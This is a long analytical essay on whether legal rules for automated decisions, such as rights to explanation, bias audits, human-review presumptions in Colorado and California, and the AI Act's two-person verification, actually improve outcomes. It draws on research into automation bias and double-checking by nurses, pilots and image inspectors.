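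According to *Digital Omnibus reality check*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, only 16.5% of the access requests it sent to companies over eight years received a satisfactory reply. Another 53.7% received an incomplete reply, and almost 30% received none. noyb judged the replies itself and published the figures to oppose a European Commission proposal to restrict the right of access. The requests also concerned personal data in general and may not be typical. Still, noyb often brings complaints and lawsuits against companies, which gave them reason to take its requests seriously, so an ordinary applicant may well do no better.

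Defenders of the right to explanation can reply that a few users can help everyone else. If one applicant finds that a bank's software attaches debts to the wrong people, the bank may fix the software for all of them. How likely this is depends on the number of people affected, *n*, and on the chance *p* that any one of them discovers the fault:

P(someone discovers it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one refused applicant in 200 asks for an explanation, 16.5% of those who ask get a satisfactory one, and half of those who get one recognise the error. The 16.5% is noyb's figure and the others are invented. Then *p* is about 0.0004. If the fault affects 200 people, the chance that anybody discovers it is about 8%. If it affects 20,000, discovery is almost certain. The reply is much more convincing for faults that affect many people than for faults that affect few, and it doesn't help people who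 were refused before the discovery.

It also matters whether people have to ask for an explanation. If the bank names the debt in every refusal letter, and one applicant in ten notices the error and complains, somebody will almost certainly discover even the fault that affects 200 people. American credit law comes closer to this than the GDPR, under which people have to request an explanation.

The formula treats each applicant's chance as independent, which is too optimistic because a lender that ignores one request will probably ignore the next. Discovering a fault may not be enough, because the lender could quietly correct one file and leave the software unchanged.

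The known cases support a narrower version of the reply. One customer's complaint led to the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which applies throughout the EU, and the Bayreuth order may influence other German courts. Both cases changed what companies must disclose, but neither shows that an explanation led a company to repair a faulty model. Behm's case did begin with one person's complaint, but he learned about his test score from a friend.

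Bauer and colleagues suggest another way one person's request could help others. Lenders know that what they tell one customer probably won't stay confidential for long, which could affect how they design their models and whether they use very opaque ones. Bauer and colleagues do not measure this effect.

Other proposals depend less on individual persistence. Bauer and colleagues would treat explanations as a public good and set up a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies to produce them. *Enabling contestation*, a paper on AI in courts, argues that the right to an explanation should be a substantive requirement that protects people's ability to contest a decision "by design", not just a procedure they can invoke.

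A simpler first step would be to make lenders publish how many explanations people request, how many decisions they appeal and how many they get reversed, with the reason for each reversal. If ten reversals in a year involved debts reported by the same phone company, a regulator could look for similar decisions that nobody had appealed.

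## Do process requirements change decisions or only the records?

A bank can meet process requirements by testing its model, logging every score and training its reviewers, and still refuse the same people as before. Explanation requirements have the same weakness, since a letter explaining a refusal can satisfy the law without helping the applicant. Counting test reports and signatures may show that an organisation ignored a process requirement, but not whether the requirement changed any decisions.

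### An audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

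The audit law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.75, or even 0.40, and keep using the tool without breaking it, though rejected women might have a claim under discrimination law. The published figure helps candidates only if it leads someone to act, such as an embarrassed employer or a candidate's lawyer.

Outsiders also can't easily tell who is complying. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and under the city's rules a score that counts no more than the other criteria usually falls outside it. A company whose website shows no audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. An inspector would have to find out how the recruiters use the score.

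Even a minimum ratio would not settle whether a tool is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The ratio is 75%, so the system fails the provider's test, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. One more interview for a woman would have raised the ratio to 100%.

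A low score on Canada's impact questionnaire can mislead too, since it may only mean that a department doesn't know its system's risks.

A duty to test changes decisions only if somebody fixes the faults the tests find. The hypothetical bank that checked 500 files helped applicants by changing how its software matched debts to people, but it could have filed the same test report without changing anything. Lawmakers can address this by requiring a minimum test result before launch, or by requiring an elected body to approve the report, as Green proposes.

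Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reported in May that American state laws were turning from compulsory bias audits to transparency. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments and imposed a duty of reasonable care. This year's replacement omits all three, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The 2024 act never took effect, so its repeal isn't evidence that such duties fail. But Colorado now relies more heavily on notices and human review, so it matters more whether that review is genuine.

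### Uber's missing reviewers

Human review is easiest to judge when no person reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on such fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them.

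The case began when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Board dates the incidents to 2018–2022, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gives 2020–2022. Both put the last incident more than three years before the fine.

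Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company called the fine disproportionate. It said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently closes accounts through automated systems alone. According to the Board, Uber has stopped the violations.

The company changed its procedure, but its statements don't show whether the complaints, the investigation or something else was the reason. Whether drivers are better off depends on what the reviewers do. If the software proposes 1,000 deactivations and reviewers reject two, drivers have gained very little unless the software was almost always right.

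The Uber case also doesn't settle how much a reviewer has to do. The ban covers decisions made solely by software, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites Ben Wagner's term for this, "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp an otherwise automatic process. Two American states have now written rules meant to distinguish rubber-stamping from review.

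### Colorado's presumption

Senate Bill 26-189, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, applies only if a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The statutory test, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), requires that the output be more than a trivial factor and that it affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer could claim of almost any score that the recruiter barely looked at it, and nobody outside the company could easily prove otherwise.

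In August the department proposed to presume that a score about a person influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw the score and the decision was consistent with it. It asked for comments on two versions, which differed in how an employer could rebut the presumption.

Under one version, the employer could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, or decided against it. The employer could also point to a documented rule that determined the decision, such as a minimum grade average. Under the other version, the employer would show that someone with the necessary authority and expertise reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information.

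A judgment that a manager records before seeing the score is much better evidence of independent assessment than one she records afterward. A manager who has already seen a low score may read the CV looking for reasons to agree with it, and most CVs contain some. Her decision will then be consistent with the CV even if the score determined it.

The rules the attorney general adopted on 19 November seem closer to the weaker version, judging by the passages quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The state presumes that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the output also counts. Including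 time is an improvement, because neither August version mentioned it.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score influenced her, but she can probably rebut this with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

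The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool. An employer that rebuts it does not owe the rejected candidate the notice or other rights that come with a covered decision. Good records of human review therefore reduce the employer's duties. This is reasonable if the records are accurate, but it also gives employers a reason to produce them as a matter of routine.

Suppose a company adds four boxes to its rejection form, for other information, time, authority and expertise. A recruiter can tick all four in ten seconds, and the attorney general would need the system's log to check them. If the recruiter ticked the boxes for 150 candidates but opened the work samples of only 20, the forms are false for most of the others. A few decisions against the software's output show only that the recruiter sometimes disagrees with it. A candidate with a low score may still have been rejected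 because of the score.

The August draft would also have given candidates a claim they could test. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the notice to describe the role of the system and of any human reviewer. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. Dun & Bradstreet made a similar claim about equal weighting to CK that did not match the actual calculation.

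An investigator could check a claim of equal weighting if the employer kept every score. If the software and the interviewers disagreed about 40 candidates and the employer sided with the software on 36, the claim would be hard to believe. The same draft required the specific principal reasons for the decision, which the statute's list leaves out, and the person's score if the decision rested on one.

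Businesses object to the cost and the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says the department has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He points out that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding and doesn't define those words. He asks for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear.

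The complaint about costs is fair, because keeping evidence of every review takes staff time. The case against the presumption is weaker, because without the presumption the attorney general would have to prove what influenced a recruiter from records that only the employer holds.

Nobody can yet say whether the rules will change hiring. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Staney reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it decides xAI's challenge. If the rules survive, an employer will have to complete a requested human review within 45 days, without AI assistance.

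### Corroboration in California

California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day, make it easier for an employer to fall outside the rules. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only decisions made without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An overworked recruiter with the right training and job title could appear to meet all three conditions, since none of them concerns how long the review takes.

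Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate California law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. As SmarterArticles describes it, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as work product, personnel records, peer reviews or witness interviews. An employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

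This requires more of the reviewer than a signature, but its value depends largely on where the supporting information comes from. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner loses its connection every afternoon, and the system records her as idle, issues three warnings, and then recommends dismissal. The reviewer finds the warnings in her personnel file and concludes that they corroborate the recommendation, but the warnings and the recommendation are all based on the same faulty scanner. A conversation with her supervisor might have exposed the fault, so a useful rule would require at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the system.

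Asking someone to corroborate an output may also encourage her to look for evidence that supports it. The bill partly guards against this by setting out what employers should do if she finds the output wrong. Corroboration would be a stronger test if she also had to record what evidence against dismissal she looked for.

SmarterArticles compares the new duty with an older dispute about Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the US labour board that its system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon later denied that the system fired people automatically and said supervisors could override it. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500. The supervisors' power to override the system doesn't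 show how many of those dismissals they examined or how many others they stopped.

An employer that relied primarily on an automated system for a decision must tell the worker so afterward and say that a person corroborated the output. The worker can then ask for a description of the data used. But an employer that says it relied on the system only in part doesn't have to corroborate the output or notify her. The new law also doesn't require advance notice, as a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have. A worker may therefore never learn that she was scored.

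The law fines employers up to $500 per violation and does not let workers sue. If, hypothetically, the authorities caught one violation in ten, the expected fine for skipping a review would be at most $50, less than the cost of an hour or two of a manager's time. Employers may still comply because they fear bad publicity or lawsuits under other laws, but the fine alone gives them little reason to review carefully.

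### Why the AI Act's duties are hard to test

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, which the postponement also covers, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that regulators can easily enforce it.

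Part of the difficulty is that the duty falls on the provider, which designs the system, while the deployer, such as an employer or bank, controls many causes of automation bias. A provider can improve the interface and put a warning in the manual, but it can't reduce the number of files each reviewer must clear or stop managers from discouraging overrides. Article 26 requires deployers to give reviewers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the requirement should include measures against it.

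Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to notify people that automation bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the act requires effective oversight. Yet a provider that fears a fine might overcorrect by designing its system to encourage reviewers to reject outputs. That could reduce automation bias but make the decisions worse, with much of the harm falling on the people affected.

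Proving a breach is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could treat biased decisions as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed, but a single wrong decision rarely establishes bias. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of wrong outputs and a biased one misses 60%. One missed error is three times as likely from the biased reviewer, which could easily still be bad luck. If she misses six errors out of ten, the ratio is

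(0.6 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.8)⁴ ≈ 46.

The evidence is now strong, but the regulator needs ten outputs that it knows are wrong. In areas such as fair hiring, people may disagree about which outputs are wrong. (The miss rates are invented.)

Laux and Ruschemeier consider two ways to get better evidence. Investigators could re-create the review as an experiment, but that would probably be too expensive and slow for a single case. Psychologists could instead develop a standard test for automation bias, but a court might give it little weight because researchers still dispute how well existing tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions.

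A regulator could also test oversight before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two methods. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that reviewers have been trained and told about overreliance, and that the system has a stop button. With an empirical test, reviewers supervise the system for a set period while researchers measure how many faulty outputs the reviewers detect and correctly override.

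Checklists are cheap, but oversight can pass one without working. Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need specialists, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Organisations may also have to repeat the tests when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result.

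That trigger would miss the worst cases. A company with perfect training certificates but reviewers who approve everything will pass the checklist. It would be better to choose companies for testing at random, or by how much harm their decisions can do.

Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. The lack of standards may discourage small firms from using AI, since they can't afford a compliance department to tell them what is enough.

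Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has raised a similar concern, focusing on the people affected. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) includes the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. The committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. It heard about harms including software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

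The committee found that technology companies are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, and it wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it.

This is consistent with Laux and Ruschemeier's view that deployers should do more, since both follow from the idea that duties should match control. The provider is usually the only one who can repair a faulty model, while the deployer decides how much time a reviewer has. If a rule puts the whole burden on either of them, that company will produce documents about things it can't change.

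### Records that could show an effect

The harder a record is to produce without doing the work it describes, the better it is as evidence. Most records can be faked or gamed to some extent, and the table lists the easiest way to do so for each.

| Record | What it can show | How to produce it while nothing improves |
|---|---|---|
| Training certificate | Someone took the course | Click through the slides |
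| Reviewer's signature | A person approved the decision | Approve everything |
| Bias audit | The tool's selection rates by group | Publish a poor result and keep the tool |
| Time stamps | Whether the reviewer had time to read the file | Leave the file open |
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the system | Set a quota for overrides |
| Judgment recorded before the output | How often the output changes people's minds | Enter a hasty guess |
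| Results on planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Plant errors that anyone would notice |
| Error rate before and after a repair | Whether the system now makes fewer mistakes | Measure easier cases the second time |

The first two rows show little more than that someone filled in a form. A bias audit contains real information about the tool, but none about what the employer did with it. Time stamps work best as evidence against an organisation. A reviewer who approved a 30-page file in eight seconds can't have read it, but one who had the file open for an hour may not have read it either.

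Override rates are easy to misread, as with the Spanish police figure of 95% agreement, but extreme ones can be informative. If reviewers approved all 10,000 outputs in a year and later checks found 300 of them wrong, the review prevented none of those errors.

Testing reviewers with planted errors makes their ordinary override rate more useful. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers override 60. In tests, the reviewers catch 60% of planted errors. If they do equally well on real errors, they caught about 30 of the 50, so the other 30 overrides rejected correct outputs. The organisation would then know that its reviewers were introducing about as many errors as they removed, which it could not learn from either rate alone.

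Recording reviewers' judgments before they see the software's output shows how often it changes their minds. Suppose a recruiter rates 200 candidates before seeing their scores, and her ratings conflict with the scores for 40 of them. If she then changes 36 of those ratings to match the scores, the software is making most of the contested decisions, even if the form records her review as independent. To find out whether she was right to change her mind, the employer would have to check a sample of the 36 against evidence that neither she nor the software had used.

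A test also needs enough planted errors. A reviewer who misses one error in ten has about a 12% chance of catching all 20 in a test (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), but only about a 0.5% chance of catching all 50. A small employer could spread the tests over a year or combine the results of several reviewers. It shouldn't choose the errors itself if a regulator will judge the results, because it would have an incentive to choose easy ones.

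These measures of reviewers don't show whether the organisation repairs the system. To show that, the organisation needs a record that links a fault to a change and then to a new measurement. In the loan example, the bank found ten wrongly matched debts in 500 files. If it changed its software, drew another 500 files in the same way and found two, it would have good, though not conclusive, evidence that the test had led to fewer wrong decisions.

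## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

If a loan officer misses four in ten wrong outputs planted as a test, the obvious remedy is to have a colleague check the outputs too. Banks have long used a second check for large transfers, which one employee enters and another has to release. This makes theft harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives the bank a second chance to notice a mistyped amount.

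In other high-risk work, the second person is there mainly to catch mistakes. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives examples from aircraft and large ships, where two or more people monitor the autopilot, and from hospitals, where a second nurse recalculates a dose and a second radiologist reads the same mammogram.

To stop a thief, a second reviewer mostly has to be honest, but she can catch a mistake only if she notices it, and she may miss it for the same reason the first reviewer did.

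### What Article 14(5) demands

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require two reviewers for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a security camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so either reviewer can stop the action by declining to confirm. The duty covers only matches and doesn't require anyone to check for people the system failed to recognise.

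The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces are exempt only if a law provides for it. But the article sets no test for what counts as disproportionate, and in these uses a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A football club that uses the technology to turn away banned fans might need two people to confirm each match, while police with an exemption could arrest someone after one officer had checked the match. The act's ordinary human oversight duties would still apply to the police system.

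Article 14(5) doesn't define "separately", and a lot depends on its meaning. On a loose reading, two officers comply if each clicks "confirm", even if the second can see that the first has already done so. A stricter reading requires the second officer to reach her own view before she learns her colleague's. The stricter reading fits the purpose better, since a second officer who just follows the first adds little. Article 14(5) also covers how providers design these systems and what measures they specify for deployers, so a provider could hide the first officer's verdict until the second has entered hers.

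### How many errors get past two people

Let *m* be the share of wrong outputs that each reviewer misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, knowing that one reviewer missed an error says nothing about whether the other did. If *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the share that both would miss if their misses were unrelated, and the second adds the overlap.

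| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 55% | 0.5 | 43% |

The last row describes reviewers who relax because they know somebody else is checking. Together they miss more errors than one careful reviewer, who misses 40%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair does worse than the careful reviewer once each member misses more than about 52% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, that threshold would be 63%.

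Even when two conscientious reviewers work separately, their misses are related if some errors are invisible in the material they both read. Suppose that of 100 wrong refusals, 25 rest on a false entry that looks normal in the file, like the phone bill that belongs to somebody else. Neither reviewer can spot those. Suppose also that each reviewer misses a fifth of the other 75, independently of her colleague.

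One reviewer then misses 25 + 15 = 40 errors. Both reviewers miss the 25 invisible errors and a twenty-fifth of the other 75, which is 3, so together they miss 28. This matches the second row of the table, where the correlation is 0.5, although neither reviewer copied the other or slacked off. A third reviewer would reduce the total only to between 25 and 26, and even a hundred reviewers would still miss the 25 invisible errors.

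Adding a second reviewer also increases the number of false objections. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound decisions and their objections are unrelated, together they block 1 − 0.9² = 19% of sound decisions. When their judgments are correlated, the second reviewer adds fewer false objections but also catches fewer additional errors. The next table shows false objections and caught errors for 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, when each reviewer misses 40% of errors.

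| Reviewers | Wrong outputs caught | Sound outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 95 |
| Two, correlation 0 | 42 | about 180 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 36 | about 138 |

In the last row, the second reviewer catches six more errors and blocks about 43 more sound outputs, or roughly seven for each error. The harm from blocking a sound output depends on the kind of decision. If a bank's sound refusal of credit is blocked, the bank either pays for another review or makes a loan it will probably lose money on. Blocking a correct match with a wanted person may let that person go free.

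### Two people watching one machine

Experiments on pairs who supervise software have mostly been discouraging. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or they passed a point on the map. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

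Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either figure. If one person follows 54% of wrong instructions, two people whose mistakes were unrelated would both follow only about 29%, so a second person with independent judgment should have made a visible difference.

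The co-pilots, though, had to work through 75 multiplication problems while they monitored the flight, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time. Two loan officers who each study the file and enter a verdict are in a better position to catch a mistake. The study also had only 48 crews, spread over several kinds of training, which is too few to rule out a small benefit from a second person.

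Telling students about the problem did help. Those who learned beforehand that people tend to follow wrong instructions from automated aids followed 2.59 of the six on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. The explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen had a significant effect.

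*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) examined effort as a possible cause. Participants cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who shared the job and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the teams did no better than one person.

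Psychologists call this social loafing, or making less effort in a group than alone. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors alone and 25% fewer with a partner catches 45%, so she misses the 55% shown in the first table. The loss is avoidable. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the teams found more failures than individuals did.

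When two bank employees sign off on a refusal, the form usually records only that both approved it. If the bank never finds out which of them missed an error, each can reasonably assume that the other's check is enough.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals have tried paired review on a much larger scale than anyone has with automated decisions. In many hospitals, two nurses must verify certain medicines before a patient gets them. The errors they check for come from people rather than software, but the second nurse, like a second loan officer, is there to catch what the first reviewer missed.

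A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested the strict version of double checking, in which each nurse checks the patient, drug, dose and other details separately. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals completed two-hour simulations with errors hidden among the medicines. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs checking independently caught 77.7% and took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

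That is a real gain, but well short of what two independent checks would achieve. If a nurse alone misses 33.7% of errors and two nurses' misses were unrelated, about 11% of errors would get past both, and the pair would catch 89%. If each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone, the actual result implies a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses. If the nurses were less careful in pairs, which may explain some of the shortfall, the correlation was lower.

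Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs. Those with at least five years of clinical work caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, which by the same calculation implies a correlation of only about 0.17. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs. This small drop could easily be chance. If it is real, correlation can't explain it, because two people who each try as hard as they would alone can't jointly miss more errors than either would alone, so the nurses must have been trying less in pairs. The trial found other evidence of this, as the less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

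The nursing trial suggests that a bank could waste the money it spends on second reviews if it gives them to junior staff because their time is cheaper. The trial doesn't show whether the same would happen with loan files.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), a simulated trial, found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses but still missed many. The evidence from ordinary hospital wards is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, most of them observational. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the review concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with a single check. Of the three good studies the review identified,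 one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

The results are weak partly because the second check is often not independent. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow the rule. Nurses get interrupted, can't find a colleague, run short of time, or see little risk in the medicine. The first nurse may tell the second what drug and dose to expect, and the second then tends to see what she expects. Researchers often count a check as done if the record shows a second signature, whatever the second nurse did. In observational studies, nurses carried out between half and nearly all of the required checks.

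A hospital's records can therefore show almost perfect double-checking even when the checks do little good. The nurses may be less at fault than a rule that requires two people when the hospital provides staff time for only one. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations, with enough staff and a workable routine.

### Two people searching the same picture

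Cymek's own experiments gave better results. Participants searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among Fs. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, because targets are rare in real screening. Breast screening finds three to five cancers in every 1,000 cases, and people tend to overlook things they seldom find.

In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone, as the first inspector of a pair, or as the second. The inspectors in a pair could not see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Members of pairs put in as much effort as people working alone, and their misses were barely correlated (about 0.07, going by the averages). Pairs made more false alarms, but these were rare over the 320 images, at 3.0 per pair and 1.6 per person.

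These pairs had an advantage over loan officers because every target was visible to anyone who looked in the right place. Loan files can contain invisible errors, which limit what a second reading can achieve. The inspectors also had not seen a machine's output, so no wrong suggestion could mislead both of them in the same direction.

Pairs also spent nearly twice as long on each image, 15.3 seconds in total compared with 8.0 for one person, so some of their success may be due to the extra time. The experiment did not test whether an employer would get better results from two reviewers with five minutes each or one reviewer with ten.

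In the second experiment, 57 people did the same task, but the second inspectors could see marks that they believed their partner had made and that the researchers had actually scripted. Every target was marked in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a good colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they were not significantly faster than people working alone. When the marks disappeared, second inspectors still found about a third of the targets, much as solo inspectors did. When Cymek combined first and second inspectors' results for that part of the task, the pairs found 67%.

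So seeing the first verdict did not ruin the second inspection, but it made second inspectors reluctant to add marks of their own. They made only 0.4 false alarms on average, fewer than either of the other groups. Their reluctance is welcome if false alarms are the main worry, but it may be a warning sign if the purpose is to catch what a colleague missed.

Earlier experiments that Cymek describes found more loafing. In one, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less, while those who could not see the ratings did not cut back. In another, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen after a less reliable colleague. A bank with good software and good first reviewers may therefore get the least careful second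 reviewers, because they rarely see anything go wrong.

Studies of real mammograms have had mixed results, as have those of medicines. In some that Cymek cites, two readers found slightly more cancers than one. One found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. In a further study, second readers who could not see the first diagnosis found marginally more cancers than those who could, but also raised slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort, so they can't show whether loafing explains the disappointing results.

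### Two examiners and one wrong face

Checking a face match differs from reading a mammogram because the software has already picked out the face most similar to the one being sought. In an invented example, police search ten million photographs for a man seen on a security camera, and one person in 100,000 looks enough like him to fool a careful examiner. The database then contains about 100 such people. If the man himself isn't in it, the software's best match will probably be one of them.

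An examiner who would correctly reject 99,999 of 100,000 random strangers now has to judge one of the few she would wrongly accept, and so does her colleague. Both compare the same blurred picture with the same photograph, and both confirm in good faith a match with an innocent man. Even if they are very good at their job, their errors in this case have a correlation close to 1.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) should work much better against careless confirmations than against wrongful arrests of look-alikes. If bad lighting, for example, leads the software to propose someone who plainly looks different, the first examiner may accept the match out of haste or automation bias. A second examiner who takes a fresh look has a good chance of catching the error.

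A second reviewer can't catch a look-alike without information from outside the images, such as whether the suspect was at work in another city at the time. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify the identification, but it doesn't require them to use anything beyond the images. Without such evidence, two trained people could confirm a false match that leads to an arrest like the one in Detroit that Green describes.

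### How to make the second review independent

The first condition is that the second reviewer should form her own verdict before seeing the first. The evidence for this is moderate. Hiding the first verdict prevented loafing in the chemicals experiment but made little difference in the image search. Still, hiding it takes almost no extra effort when both reviewers have to study the case anyway, and it lets the organisation see how often they disagree.

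Withholding the first reviewer's reasons from the second conflicts with one version of four-eyes review. De Cooman would have the second reviewer approve the first one's written reasons, so she has to read them. She could record her own judgment from the evidence before reading her colleague's reasons. If she then changes her mind, the change should appear in the log.

The same applies to the software's output. If both reviewers see a score of 320 out of 1,000 before they read the file, they share a starting point, even if the bank carefully separates them afterwards. The bank could show the score to the first reviewer and withhold it from the second. None of these experiments tested this, so a bank that tries it should measure whether it helps.

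The second reviewer should use different evidence from the first. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of medicine. By that definition, a loan officer who compares a score with the file it was calculated from has barely checked anything, because the score will be consistent with any false entry in the file. To check the file, the officer could compare it with the phone company's own record.

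When the errors are in the data, checking sources outside the file matters more than hiding the verdict. In the example with 25 invisible errors in 100, suppose the second reviewer contacts creditors and asks the applicant about each negative entry, and so misses only a fifth of the errors, whether visible or invisible. The first reviewer still misses 40 and the second misses a fifth of those, so 8 get past both. If both reviewers only read the file, 28 get past them.

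The last condition is that the second reviewer can refuse to sign off without being penalized. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. If a second reviewer would notice 60% of errors but keeps quiet about 30% of the ones she notices, she stops only 42%. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, about 23% of errors (0.40 × 0.58) then get past both, instead of 16%. Hiding the first reviewer's name as well as the verdict would help, because she can't defer to a manager if she doesn't know the manager has already approved the refusal.

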